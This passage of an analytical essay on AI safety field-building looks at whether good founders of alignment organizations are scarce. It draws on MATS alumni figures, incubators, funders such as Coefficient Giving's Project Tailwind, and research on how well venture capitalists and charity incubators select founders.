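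Some entries on the list are also not organizations in the relevant sense. Six of the 14 technical entries for 2022 are university groups, one of them a student team, and these take much less work to build than an independent institute. More than half of the 70 technical entries have five or fewer staff, and a few are one person working alone. But readers of the list thought it left out dozens of organizations, including research institutes in China and academics who do safety work under another name.

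The list's largest gap is organizations that failed. Only three of the 70 technical entries have a closing date, and one of them is MIRI, a research institute that stopped its technical work in 2024 but continued as an advocacy group. It would be surprising if so few young organizations had failed, and a list compiled in 2025 tends to miss those that no longer have a website. Kidd told Haimes that many projects to grow the field started around the summer of 2022, when money was plentiful, and that MATS is one of the few that survived.

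A list of only the organizations that survived can hide how many people are willing to found one. If 40 organizations start and 25 close within two years, the list has 15 names, and the field has plenty of people willing to found but perhaps few who do it well. If 15 start and all survive, the list also has 15 names, but the field has few founders and they are good.

### Do the researchers in training go on to found?

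The best-known figure for individual founders comes from MATS, which announced in late 2025 that 10% of alumni who had finished before 2025 had co-founded active AI safety or security start-ups. For its summer 2026 programme, MATS reported 446 fellows so far and said that around 10% of alumni had co-founded start-ups. If that share holds for all 446, about 45 people have co-founded start-ups, in a field where Kidd counts about 150 organizations.

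One in ten is high for a programme that selects people for research. It is evidence against the idea that people who worry about AI are too cautious to found anything. However, these people are unusually able and well connected, and they had already shown some willingness to take risks by moving into a new field.

The figure has several weaknesses. MATS reports it in advertisements for its own programme. It counts co-founders separately, so 45 founders could mean 20 organizations. It also includes founders of companies that sell products as well as founders of research institutes, and it doesn't show who managed the staff. However, the late 2025 figure leaves out alumni whose organizations have closed, so in that respect it undercounts founders.

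Founding an organization can also take years, so recent cohorts make the share of founders look low. MATS reported on 36 fellows who continued their research after the spring 2024 programme. About five months later, one had co-founded something, a third were doing independent research and 17% had not found a job. Some of the independent researchers may found organizations later, once they have better results to show.

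The surveys of alumni do not settle the matter either. An early one mentioned founding an organization only as an example of what people might write in a box for other outcomes. MATS reported that 16 people, or 20% of respondents, wrote something there, and that several mentioned starting research organizations. The later survey of 123 alumni, analysed in MATS (2026), recorded what type of organization people worked for, so it would not distinguish a founder from a junior employee of the same institute. Engaged and successful alumni were also more likely to reply.

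In that survey, 21 people credited MATS with giving them a mentor's reference, and 24 mentioned professional connections. Kidd thinks references are a large part of why alumni succeed as founders. If so, the 10% figure partly measures how easily funders can check on MATS alumni, and no count includes equally able people who never met a well-known mentor.

MATS has started to select for founding as well as research. Its *Founding & Field-Building* describes a new track for people who want to start organizations, and explains that there are more promising ideas than "general managers" to champion them. It also says that the available money is outpacing the field's capacity to use it. The first cohort was due to begin on 28 September 2026 (MATS, 2026), so the field may soon learn how many people apply to be founders when the same programme also offers research places, a figure it has lacked.

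### Applicants to incubators

Incubators select would-be founders and give them training, contacts, money or a co-founder. They should have the best evidence on founders because they see people who want to found organizations before anyone has funded them.

Catalyze Impact received more than 200 applications for its pilot programme and incubated 11 organizations. Participants said the programme had either made their organization possible or brought it forward by 11 months on average. The second group already had an organization or a plan for one, so the programme did not create all 11. Catalyze still described the main problem as a lack of talented founders.

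Catalyze's new programme had 200 applicants, or about 9 for each place, assuming its organizations had two founders each. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for about 120 places in the summer of 2026, or roughly 18 for each place. So founders might be scarcer than researchers, but MATS may also have drawn more applicants because it had been running for years, was much better known, and pays its fellows.

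The number of applicants is also weak evidence of their quality. Perhaps 20 of the 200 were good and Catalyze found nearly all of them, or perhaps 80 were good and it had room for only a few. Catalyze's complaint that founders are the bottleneck fits the first case better, but that claim also gives donors a reason to support incubators. Catalyze could help distinguish the two cases by publishing how many applicants it would have accepted with unlimited space.

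Survival is a better test of quality, but the organizations are young. The 11 took part in a London programme in the winter of 2024/25, and Catalyze Impact said soon afterwards that a number of them had received initial funding. Figures on how many are still running and how much they have raised would be more useful than the participants' own estimates of how much time the programme saved them. Constellation also has an incubator, which offers office space, operational support and access to its network, but that doesn't show how many good founders want this help.

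Seldon Labs runs an accelerator for AI security start-ups and invests in the ones it accepts. It reported that the companies in its first batch, which include Andon Labs, Lucid Computing and Workshop Labs, went on to raise more than $10 million in total. When a reader asked how much of this would have happened anyway, Esben Kran, one of Seldon's founders, claimed responsibility for at least $565,000 of direct investment, which is under 6% of the total. He also listed help that is harder to measure, such as advice on hiring and on dealing with investors. The investors evidently thought these founders were good, and most of the founders would probably have raised money without Seldon.

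Seldon planned to take 5 to 10 teams in its second batch, between January and April 2026. It listed as one of the most likely ways the batch could fail that too few of the best applicants would take part, because key founders might join AI companies or take other roles instead. Those people would be able to found a company and interested enough to apply for help with it. They would not appear on any list of organizations, and a funder would not know they had considered founding one.

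## How do AI safety funders judge people who want to found an organization?

Most people who want to found an independent alignment nonprofit have to convince a grantmaker. In 2023 the largest funder was Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Ajeya Cotra, who was then responsible for its technical AI safety grants, wrote in a reply to Hobbhahn's essay *There should be more AI safety orgs* that it had a "different and higher bar" for funding someone to start an organization than for funding the same person to do a doctorate or change careers.

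In Open Philanthropy's experience, seed money for new organizations often led to complications that academic research and career grants did not, particularly when the founders were young or inexperienced. Cotra did not describe the complications, but one could be bad management that nobody corrects. A university has people who can step in if a professor manages badly, while a new institute may have nobody above the founder except a board that the founder chose.

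She was also the only person at Open Philanthropy working mainly on technical grants, and she had spent her first few months on applicants who lost funding when FTX collapsed. Open Philanthropy had no settled policy on new organizations, so she had to think through each one from scratch. She was very uncertain about the subject and could imagine changing her mind. Her higher bar therefore reflected a shortage of staff as well as doubts about founders, and a rejected founder could not have known which had led to the rejection.

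The Long-Term Future Fund had similar priorities. In the same discussion, one of its managers, speaking personally, guessed that even with twice as much money the fund would rather support additional independent researchers and its existing grantees than most new organizations.

Hobbhahn wanted funders to rely less on judging founders in advance and more on trying them out. He proposed a starter package of $100,000 to $300,000 per person for a group of up to five, for about a year. A fairly junior group with a reasonable plan would qualify, because most of its members would otherwise not be working on AI safety. The group would disband if the project failed. He named two such researchers whose agendas he would have backed with at least $500,000 for a year. He was confident about their research, and the trial would show whether they could run an organization.

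### What Project Tailwind asks of founders

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, its first open call for founders. It wants "philanthropic founders", who care more about solving big problems than about making big profits. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the job is hard because founders have to argue convincingly that their work would reduce catastrophic risk, then make progress without sales figures to show whether they are succeeding, in a field where experts disagree about basic assumptions. They also have to hire, manage and raise money like the founders of any start-up. Coefficient Giving is looking for ambitious people who move quickly, set priorities ruthlessly and can build excellent teams as they grow.

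It advises people not to found an organization unless they are ready to give the work considerable time over several years. It also warns that some projects would do better inside an existing organization, which may already have the expertise, relationships or scarce resources they need. It suggests that would-be founders talk to people who might already be working on the problem. They can also ask for money to start a team at an existing organization instead, which gives a researcher with a good agenda and no wish to run an institute another way to get the agenda funded.

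Project Tailwind's pre-seed grants of $200,000 to $2 million usually last 9 to 18 months and pay for developing an idea, building a team and testing the approach. Its seed grants start at $2 million and let a founding team launch and expand an organization. Its largest grants, of $20 million or more, go to new organizations with an exceptional founding team or to proven ones that want to grow.

The pre-seed grant is close to what Hobbhahn had asked for, since five people at his rates would cost $500,000 to $1.5 million. Founders don't need a legal entity to get one, and can ask for seed money after as little as three months if the work is going well.

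A trial like this can save a funder a lot of money. Suppose ten founders apply, three of them would run a good organization, and the funder can't tell which three. Giving all ten a $5 million seed grant would cost $50 million, while giving all ten a $500,000 pre-seed grant and then seed grants to the three good founders would cost $20 million. The saving depends on the trial revealing who can manage, and a year with three colleagues may not show how someone will cope with fifteen. Apollo's difficulties with supervision and fundraising came when it was already much larger than that.

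Coefficient Giving automatically rejects submissions that aren't directly related to catastrophic risks from AI or that its systems identify as written by AI. It then invites promising candidates to send a proposal describing their track record, relevant capabilities and vision for the project. A short pitch meeting with staff follows, and especially strong candidates may skip the proposal and go straight to it. Coefficient Giving aims to decide quickly after the meeting and pay soon afterwards. It doesn't expect to answer every submission, so some founders will never learn whether the problem was their research, their management experience or a mistaken judgement by the software.

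Founders who lack a project can take one from a list. According to Coefficient Giving's *Build something important*, every idea on it has the backing of a grantmaker who has studied the problem and would like to pay for work on it. But the list is far from complete, and Coefficient Giving expects the best founders to have convictions of their own. A founder who takes an idea from the list has less need to find an important question, but still has to defend an answer to it.

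### Does Coefficient Giving want both abilities in one person?

On paper, it does not. Coefficient Giving is particularly excited about people with "any of the following":

- strong technical ability
- experience of building complex hardware, software or security-critical systems
- deep research expertise in machine learning or a related field
- experience of auditing AI systems or of testing them by attacking them
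- experience of founding or expanding companies, nonprofits, programmes or events
- exceptional communication skills
- an excellent record of spotting talent.

A researcher who has never managed anyone could qualify under this list, and so could a manager who has never published a paper. In the earlier hypothetical field of 1,000 people, a funder that required both abilities would consider 5 people, while one that accepted either would consider 145.

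However, the list describes who looks promising, and the general description of founders still includes the ability to build excellent teams. A grantmaker could invite a brilliant researcher to a pitch meeting because of their research, then turn them down because they seem unable to hire. Perhaps only a handful of the 145 would remain after the meetings. The call also covers much more than alignment research, so someone who knows how to run events might be a good founder for a training programme but not for an interpretability lab.

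At least in what it publishes, Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, does not assume that one person must be able to both lead research and run an organization. It offers pre-seed money to individuals or founding teams, partly so that they can build a team, and it describes seed grants as money for a founding team. A researcher who has no one to run the organization can therefore apply, use part of the first grant to find someone, and apply again for more money.

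Coefficient Giving's recent choices are harder to interpret. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of that work announced its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new organization led by the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving. Another $10 million went to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist, to start an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved that grant 12 days after the first conversation. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, the institute aims to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January and have 30 to 100 by September 2027.

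Twelve days is not very long to find out whether a Fields medallist can manage a hundred people, or whether someone else will do it for him, though it is probably enough to confirm that he is an outstanding mathematician. Coefficient Giving seems to have bet that his scientific reputation will attract good people and that the organization can solve its management problems later. That may be sensible, but the grant is weak evidence of whether Coefficient Giving would back an excellent manager with a modest research record as quickly.

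The two grants also don't show that Coefficient Giving has dropped Cotra's higher bar. She was worried mainly about younger and less experienced founders, and Irving and Tsimerman are both experienced and well known. Grants to lesser-known people would be better evidence that it had dropped the bar. Coefficient Giving last changed the call's front page on 9 September 2026 and does not seem to have announced any results by early October.

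### Recruiting founders who did not apply

Coefficient Giving also does what it calls active grantmaking, where it chooses a project and then looks for someone to found it. Funders usually judge ideas that founders bring to them.

Coefficient Giving's staff begin by defining a gap. They write up how important, neglected and tractable a possible project is, and they interview outside experts, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, an advertisement for a fellowship with the technical team. In *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from May 2026, a Coefficient Giving team leader gave examples of the results, including more specialized outside auditors and a credible scorecard that compares AI companies.

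Next, funders look for a founder. Coefficient Giving thinks many people, especially staff at the leading AI companies, could do more good by starting their own projects. Project Tailwind widens the search with talent scouts, a bounty for successful referrals, and pitch days that other organizations help host.

The person may have a good job and no plan to leave it, so Coefficient Giving then has to convince them that the work is important and will be properly funded. Finally, the staff adapt the project to suit the founder and help set it up quickly. For instance, if someone they approached to build an auditing company had a better idea about what to audit, the staff would change the plan.

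Headhunting could help people who can manage but have no agenda, because the funder helps choose one. It may help alignment research less than it helps auditing or incident reporting. A funder can describe what a good incident database would do, but it is harder to specify a new theory of how models become deceptive and then convince a recruit of it. For that kind of work, Coefficient Giving probably has to find a researcher who already has the idea.

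Headhunting also makes it harder for a grantmaker to judge a founder critically. A grantmaker can look for weaknesses in a stranger who applies, but will find it awkward to conclude that someone they spent weeks persuading to leave a job can't manage after all. The same grantmaker may have designed the project and chosen its founder, and may then have to decide whether to renew the grant. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active approval from only one other person, so a lot depends on whether that colleague is willing to object.

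Coefficient Giving's staff say that headhunting has gone very well but takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications. They haven't published figures on how many people they approached, how many agreed or how the organizations did. According to the recruitment post from May, Coefficient Giving closed a request for proposals to make room for headhunting, although founders can apply again through Project Tailwind.

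### What other funders and incubators look at

Other selectors rely on different evidence, and some kinds of evidence are much better for judging research than for judging management.

| Selector | Main evidence | What it shows best |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Applications, written follow-up questions, and the views of people whom its temporary recommenders trust | Reputation and past results |
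| Long-Term Future Fund | An application that one investigator scores, sometimes with colleagues | Quality of the research plan |
| Manifund | Public proposals, public comments, and the judgement of individuals with money to give away | How a founder answers criticism |
| Catalyze Impact | An application, then a programme with mentors and possible funders | How founders develop and work with others |
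| Constellation's Generator Residency | Three months in which residents pitch and run their own projects | Ability to get a project going |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund appoints recommenders for each round, and they have a month or two to read about many organizations. The blogger thezvi (2025) writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he has been a recommender three times. He found few worthy applications in 2021, plenty in 2024 and still more in 2025. In the last two rounds he worked well over the required hours and still could not seriously investigate every promising application, so he thought relying substantially on rules of thumb was inevitable.

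Rules of thumb work better for established groups than for founders. A recommender can look at what an existing institute has published and ask other researchers about it. A founder who hasn't started yet has only a personal record, and the quickest way to check it is to ask a mutual acquaintance. One of the fund's recommenders told an advocacy group in Washington that he wasn't an insider there and had mainly deferred to people who were.

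At the Long-Term Future Fund, an investigator scores each application from −5 to +5, and other managers may add their own scores. The fund makes the grant if the average is above a threshold, which has ranged from 2.0 to 2.9. Suppose a researcher with a brilliant agenda who doesn't know how to manage gets a 4 from a manager who cares most about the agenda and a 1 from another who has run an organization. The average is 2.5, so the founder would be funded at a threshold of 2.4 but not at 2.9. The average doesn't show the managers' disagreement, which is the most useful thing the fund has learned about the founder.

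Incubators can watch would-be founders work for weeks, and probably learn more about how well they manage than any application form could show. But incubators first have to choose whom to admit, and Catalyze probably rejected most applicants to its pilot before anyone had spent much time with them.

A paid work test, like the one Draganov and Robertson gave their job applicants, would be a cheap way to learn more at that stage. At their rate of about $200 a person, testing 200 would-be founders would cost $40,000, a fifth of the smallest Project Tailwind grant. Half of the test could ask for a research plan and the other half for a plan to rescue a project that is late because two colleagues disagree. The second half would be hard to grade, and a good written answer doesn't prove that someone can have that conversation with the colleagues, but it would still be more evidence than a list of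 publications.

### Does research experience decide who looks credible?

Kidd complains that founders have no clear way to get noticed. The surest way to earn credibility is probably through a research training programme, but these programmes reject many people who would have been better managers. Funders who look for founders among the graduates will find plenty of researchers and may conclude that managers are scarce.

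One person who replied to Hobbhahn in 2023 seemed to have some ability both to lead alignment research and to run an organization. He was an experienced data scientist who had led a team and run hundreds of model training jobs for a company. He had worked on alignment independently for a year and a half, partly with a small grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, and had enough research ideas to keep a handful of employees busy. Alignment groups had repeatedly rejected him for jobs. He wanted to start an organization, but later added that his comment had led to a good position elsewhere. He may have had weaknesses that he didn't mention, and employers often have good reasons for turning someone down. Still, he had no obvious way to show a funder that he could lead a research group, except by joining one first.

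Project Tailwind addresses part of this criticism. It counts experience of running companies, programmes or events, or a record of spotting talent, as a reason to be interested in someone. Founders don't need to have been through MATS or to have written a paper. Talent scouts could also find managers who have never heard of these programmes, if the scouts look outside their own circles. The referral bounty may do less to widen the search, because people tend to recommend people they know.

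Coefficient Giving also suggests that founders who talk to people already working on a problem will end up with credible supporters. This is good advice, since those people can spot a bad idea and may become colleagues. But it is easier to follow for a researcher who has spent a year in Berkeley than for someone who runs a hospital department in Leeds.

Funders have reasonable grounds for relying on research experience. Choosing a bad agenda can waste a new organization's entire budget, and a mentor who has watched someone do research for months knows things that a grantmaker can't learn in an interview. Time in the field is also some evidence that a person cares about safety and isn't just looking for money. These reasons apply much more to whoever sets the agenda than to whoever runs the organization. Funders could ask a researcher for references from mentors and an operator for references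 from former employees.

### Do grantmakers know enough about founders?

Some critics doubt the grantmakers' qualifications more than the founders'. In June 2025, the head of a Washington advocacy group that had run out of money looked up the backgrounds of the AI safety staff at five large funders, including Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He found essentially nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation. A few had worked for mainstream charities, and one had spent a decade in a role that probably involved fundraising. Most had come to grantmaking from AI safety research or small effective altruist organizations.

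He also objected to how informally funders decided. Open Philanthropy had told his group in a letter that it doubted the group's political aptitudes, but gave no score and didn't explain how it had judged them. A similar letter would be of little use to a founder who seems unable to manage. He wanted funders to publish criteria with points for each, as he had done when assessing homelessness services, and to explain any decision to ignore the scores.

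He had an obvious grievance, since these funders had turned down his group, and he was writing about advocacy rather than research. But the letters he published were vague, and a founder would have the same trouble with them.

The grantmakers he spoke to defended their approach. One worried that applicants would chase whatever the funder measured, for example by holding hundreds of useless meetings if meetings earned points. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any good fund had formal criteria and said that the fund deliberately employs people with different principles. Several mainstream foundations do publish scoring systems, so the manager was mistaken about that, but having people who disagree is valuable.

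Points would also be a risky way to judge founders. His homelessness scores used results such as the share of clients who had health insurance, and a first-time founder has no such results. A total can also hide an important weakness, since a founder with 9 for research and 3 for management scores the same as one with 6 for each. If one person has to do both jobs, the second founder is probably the better choice, as in Lazear's model, but the first may be better if they already have a good partner. A useful form would have separate scores for research and management and a question about who will do each job.

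Coefficient Giving responds to doubts about its staff's experience by saying that they have made hundreds of AI grants since 2015, have seen the results of many of them, and know things about grantees that outsiders don't. According to MATS's list, the technical team's backgrounds are more varied than the criticism implies. Jake Mendel was a research scientist at Apollo, and Max Nadeau did machine learning research. Lucas Le Merlus Schmuck was a consultant at Bain, and Ben Bateman directed operations at a biology fund after six years at the charity evaluator GiveWell. The critic would probably count GiveWell as part of the same small circle, but working there is serious training in assessing charities.

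Grantmakers' lack of management experience is more worrying. *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, written by a team leader, says that general grantmaking jobs often suit people straight out of university, and that several such recruits quickly moved large sums and contributed to strategy. The fellows whom MATS places with the technical team may also help to lead investigations. Bright people in their twenties can probably learn to judge a research proposal quite fast, but few of them will have fired anyone or rescued a failing team, so they may not notice the signs that a founder can't do those things.

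Experience would not have prevented every mistake, though. A commenter on the recruitment post thought Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI looked fairly terrible in hindsight and wanted a public account of what had gone wrong. Hobbhahn had named the same grant as a reason for funders' caution, because OpenAI became one of the biggest contributors to the race to build more capable AI. OpenAI's founders could evidently raise money, recruit excellent people and choose a research direction, so a funder looking only for research vision and management ability would have found both. The funder also needed to predict how the founders would use these abilities once they had other sources of money.

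Another approach is to make the judgement more explicit without scoring the founders themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 456* invites people who know the field to weight about 80 AI safety accomplishments, as part of an attempt to model some of AI grantmaking and perhaps one day automate it. A second version asks them to predict the organizer's own answers, which helps to separate real differences of opinion from careless answers. The results could show which accomplishments grantmakers value and how much they disagree. They would not show whether a particular person can produce those accomplishments, which is what a funder most wants to know about a first-time founder.

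Grantmakers also find it hard to learn from experience when they can't tell whether a piece of research made a catastrophe less likely. They can judge management sooner, because within two years of a grant they can see whether the organization filled its posts, kept good people, and finished projects or stopped them at sensible times. Coefficient Giving could compare these results with what its grantmakers wrote about each founder before the grant, starting with its years of past grants.

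## How well can anyone predict who will be a good founder?

When Coefficient Giving says it gets few promising applications, it assumes that its staff can recognize a promising founder. If they often miss good founders, founders will look scarcer than they are. Venture capitalists (VCs), who buy shares in young companies, face the same problem, but they have a big advantage over grantmakers because a company's value eventually shows whether they were right.

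### Do investors' judgements of founders come true?

VCs tend to think people matter most. In *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?*, Gornall (2019) summarized a survey of almost 900 VCs that he ran with Paul Gompers, Steven Kaplan and Ilya Strebulaev. The average firm considered 200 companies a year and invested in four. The founding or management team was an important factor for 95% of firms and the most important one for 47%, while 37% gave most weight to the business itself, such as its product or market. Asked about past investments, 96% said the team contributed to their successes and 92% said it contributed to their failures. But an investor who backs a company because of its founder will naturally credit the founder when it does well.

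*Attracting Early Stage Investors* (Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws, 2017) reports an experiment on AngelList, an online platform that introduces start-ups to investors. The researchers sent nearly 17,000 emails to 4,500 investors and randomly varied what each email revealed about a start-up. Investors responded strongly to information about the founders, but not to information about the company's progress or its existing lead investors. Investors who knew the field, and could judge the idea for themselves, responded just as strongly, which suggests that they weren't just treating good founders as a sign of a good idea. Bernstein told Stanford Graduate School of Business that investors probably care whether the founders can carry the idea out. The experiment measured only whether investors wanted to hear more, so it doesn't show whether they judged the founders correctly.

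*Venture Capital Start-up Selection* (Jang and Kaplan, 2025) uses the records of one VC firm in Chicago, which considered more than 8,000 start-ups from 2015 to 2021, scored 366 of them in depth and invested in 114. About 10% of all the start-ups later raised at least $10 million, compared with 15% of those the firm scored and rejected and 32% of those it funded. So the firm could pick better than chance, although its money and introductions may have helped the companies it chose, and about two-thirds of those companies never raised that much.

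The firm's scores for founders were much less useful. They covered things a grantmaker might ask about, including skills, industry experience, earlier companies, passion for the project and the quality of the advisers. A high team score predicted that a start-up would raise its first $1 million, but not whether it would raise more than $10 million or survive. The scores for market and product predicted both of those outcomes better. Perhaps team scores predict early funding because other investors like the same things in a founder. If grantmakers judge founders in a similar way, a high score may mostly predict that other grantmakers will like the founder too.

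Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg (2009), in *Should Investors Bet on the Jockey or the Horse?*, followed 50 VC-backed companies from an early business plan to the stock market. Only one changed its core business. But only 72% of the chief executives at the stock market listing had held the job when the company wrote its plan, and about three years after the listing that share was 44%. Kaplan and his co-authors concluded that investors should give somewhat more weight to the business and less to the founders, because they can replace a poor manager more easily than a poor idea. Since every company in the sample did well enough to go public, the study can't show how often bad founders ruin companies.

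Grantmakers probably have to predict better than VCs, because they have fewer ways to correct a mistake. A VC firm often has enough control to bring in a new chief executive, while a grantmaker can usually do little more than stop funding the organization. In alignment, the nearest thing to a business idea is the research agenda, which is often in the founder's head. An institute that loses its founder may therefore lose its agenda too, whereas a company would still have its patents and customers.

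Founders' age and industry experience do predict success on average. *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (Azoulay, Jones and colleagues, 2020) used American administrative records and found that the founders of the fastest-growing one in 1,000 new companies were 45 on average when they started. The average for all 2.7 million founders in the records was 42, according to NBER's *When It Comes to Entrepreneurs, Youth Isn't Everything*. Experience in the same industry predicted much higher rates of success. This supports Cotra's caution about young and inexperienced founders, but a three-year difference in average age is very little help in judging any one applicant. Alignment is also such a young field that few people of 45 have long experience of it.

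### What employers know about picking people

Employers have studied selection for much longer than funders have. Researchers judge a selection method by the correlation between candidates' scores and their later job performance, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Employers see only how the people they hired perform, which usually lowers the correlation. If a basketball coach picks only players over two metres tall, height will hardly predict who plays best on that team, even though it matters a lot in the general population. Researchers therefore adjust their correlations upwards.

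Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that earlier reviews had adjusted the correlations between hiring methods and job performance too far upward. In their recalculation, most of the methods that had ranked high still did, but with correlations 0.10 to 0.20 lower. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions and is scored the same way, ranked highest, ahead of work samples and tests of general mental ability. Some specialists dispute the new calculations. Both the old and new figures are averages for ordinary jobs, where many people do similar work and a manager can rate them. A founder's work varies more, and their performance is probably harder to predict.

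The problem of the tall basketball players may also explain a 2014 result that Jang and Kaplan cite, in which one successful VC firm's scores for the companies it had funded were unrelated to how those companies turned out. The scores could still have been good at separating the funded companies from the hopeless ones the firm rejected. A grantmaker who looks only at funded founders could wrongly conclude that a useful score was worthless.

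### What a charity incubator has found

There is little research on what makes new nonprofits succeed, partly because people mostly study the successes, according to The Conversation's *Some new nonprofits take off, others flop and nobody knows why*. Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator now called Ambitious Impact (AIM), has more evidence to draw on than most. Its founders work on charity ideas that its staff have researched, mainly in global health and animal welfare.

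In Charity Entrepreneurship's experience, founders are consistently the strongest predictor of how well a charity will do. Its *Tips for people considering starting new incubators* attributes most of the impact to the top 20% of the incubator's founders, and estimates that training 50 people instead of 30 might add only 20% to total impact. The piece also guesses that fewer than 5% of people are suited to founding a nonprofit. In reply to a reader's question, the incubator put the correlation between its vetting and charities' results two years later at about 0.7.

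That would be a remarkable figure, but the reply leaves out how the incubator measured results and how many charities it counted. If there were 30, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.85. The incubator's opinion of a founder may also affect how well the charity does. Savoie (2025), in *AMA with Ambitious Impact’s Co-founder & CEO Joey Savoie*, an online question session, said that some funders are more excited about AIM's charities than about identical charities from elsewhere. If AIM recommends its favourite founders more warmly, they will raise money more easily, and its predictions will look more accurate than they were.

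In 2019, Charity Entrepreneurship accepted 17 of 145 applicants to its incubator. It reported that acceptance had a correlation of about 0.59 with interview scores and about 0.47 with test task scores. Because the incubator used these scores to decide whom to accept, the correlations show what counted in the decision, not what makes a good founder. The interview and test task scores had a correlation of only about 0.2 with each other. The incubator thought that they probably measured different abilities, as it had intended, but one of them may have measured very little.

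Savoie's impression is that AIM used to underrate hard work and overrate experience in the charity's subject, and that its best founders are gritty, good at solving problems and strongly motivated to do good. He would definitely choose an entrepreneur with no research skills over a researcher with no entrepreneurial skills, because academics have struggled in the programme and entrepreneurs have done really well. This is discouraging for researchers who want to found something, but a founder in alignment usually has to work out what the organization should do, unless a funder or a partner supplies the agenda. AIM's founders don't have to do this from scratch, which may also be why AIM finds experience in the subject less important than Azoulay and colleagues did.

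AIM's mistakes are harder to see. Its director of recruitment says that AIM rejected him in 2021 and accepted him in 2022. He later co-founded the Maternal Health Initiative, which piloted a family planning training programme with Ghana's health service. He and his co-founder then closed it because they decided that other health projects would probably do more good for the money. It is unclear which of AIM's two decisions was wrong. The charity did not last, but few founders would have been so honest about their own project, and AIM evidently thought well enough of him to put him in charge of recruitment.

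Savoie also tried a couple of times to help people found charities outside the programme after they had narrowly missed a place on it. In a reply to *Why doesn't AIM maintain a near-miss founder pool*, he said this had not produced especially strong charities. Perhaps AIM had been right to reject these people, but they also had to manage without the other participants, the seed funders and the time to test a partnership. Savoie thinks half of the programme would give about 5% of its value.

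A separate AIM programme for people who want to found companies and give away much of the proceeds received more than 3,000 applications and selected 38 founders. Baas and T.K. (2026) wrote in *AIM's Founding to Give Program* that the talent had pleasantly surprised them and that many participants had founded companies before. So searching in a new place can turn up more good founders than the searchers expected, although AIM has decided not to run the programme again for now.

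### What happens when the bar is high

A funder can mistakenly fund someone who then fails (a false positive) or reject someone who would have succeeded (a false negative). Suppose that 200 people apply for grants, 20 of them would build a good organization, and the funder funds the applicants it scores highest. The table shows how many of the 20 it would find if its scores had a correlation with founders' real ability of 0.4 (an invented figure) or 0.7 (the figure Charity Entrepreneurship gave). It assumes that scores and ability both follow a bell curve.

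| Number of grants | Good founders funded (correlation 0.4) | Good founders rejected | Good founders funded (correlation 0.7) | Good founders rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 17 | 6 | 14 |
| 20 | 5 | 15 | 9 | 11 |
| 40 | 9 | 11 | 14 | 6 |

With ten grants and a correlation of 0.4, seven of the ten founders would disappoint the funder. The funder might well conclude that good founders are rare and raise its bar, even though it had just rejected 17 good ones. Most of those 17 would go back to their jobs, and the funder would never learn that it had been wrong to reject them.

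But the funder could be right that good founders are rare. If only 7 of the 200 applicants were good and its scores had a correlation of 0.7, about three of its ten grants would still succeed. A mediocre judge choosing from a pool with a fair number of good founders could have the same record as an excellent judge choosing from a pool with few. So a low success rate among funded founders is very weak evidence that founders are scarce, and the funder can't get much better evidence without learning what happened to the applicants it rejected.

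If the funder in the example lowered its bar and made 20 grants instead of 10, at a correlation of 0.4, it would fund about two more good founders and eight more who fail. At $500,000 each, which is within the range of Project Tailwind's pre-seed grants, the ten extra grants would cost $5 million, or about $2.5 million for each good founder. That is only a little more than Coefficient Giving's smallest seed grant, so the extra grants may be good value unless the eight failures do real damage or take up too much staff time. With better scores, at a correlation of 0.7, the funder would find about twice as many good founders with only ten grants.

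### When the judges disagree

Changing how judges work together can improve their scores. *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?* (Fitzgerald and Ray, 2025) studied an accelerator run by an American VC firm, covering more than 7,000 start-ups and 18,500 scores from individual judges. The judges often disagreed about the same application. If the firm had relied on each start-up's lowest pre-interview score, almost half of the companies it eventually chose might never have been interviewed.

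Some of the disagreement came from judges who favoured people like themselves. Judges who shared a founder's gender, ethnicity or school gave scores 8–11% higher at the first stage, and their scores predicted later performance less well. The bias was mostly a problem when judges worked alone. When they interviewed founders together, they asked more about the business and chose better companies. This is a particular concern for AI safety funders, because the field is small and a grantmaker may well share friends and former mentors with an applicant. Interviewing applicants in pairs would be an easy precaution.

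Fitzgerald and Ray also compared rules for combining scores. Companies chosen by broad agreement were better on average, but funding any company that one judge strongly supported seemed better at finding the rare outstanding ones. Its results also varied much more. The Long-Term Future Fund's average score is a form of broad agreement, while Coefficient Giving, where a grantmaker usually needs only one colleague's approval, is closer to relying on a single supporter. The single-supporter approach suits a funder who hopes for a few exceptional institutes, but a funder who fears that a bad organization could do great harm should probably want more people to agree.

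### Why it is harder in AI safety

Few venture investors build a good record, even though profit is a clear measure of success. *Human Capital in Venture Capital* (Jackson and Strebulaev, 2026) covers more than 100,000 people at American VC firms. Fewer than 40% of those with any investments ever got credit for a successful one, and 5% of VCs produced 90% of the profits. The researchers think lasting skill explains part of the difference. If only a few people are good at choosing founders, a field needs a way to identify them, and AI safety has no profits to go by.

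A funder could instead test its ratings of founders against later fundraising. Jang and Kaplan did this, and could check fundraising against the VC firm's returns, which were higher for start-ups that had raised more. In AI safety, later fundraising mostly shows what the same few funders think. If Coefficient Giving rated a founder highly, made a grant and then renewed it, the rating would look accurate even if the research had been useless.

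Experts also disagree about what counts as success. A funder who thinks deceptive AI is the main danger may count Apollo as a great success, while one who doubts that tests of behaviour can catch a clever deceiver may not, even if they agree on everything Apollo has done. Suppose two experts' ratings of the same organizations have a correlation of 0.5, and the differences are random errors around the truth. Even a perfect prediction would then have a correlation of only about 0.7 (the square root of 0.5) with either expert's ratings. A funder might therefore abandon a good method of choosing founders because the experts judging its results disagreed.

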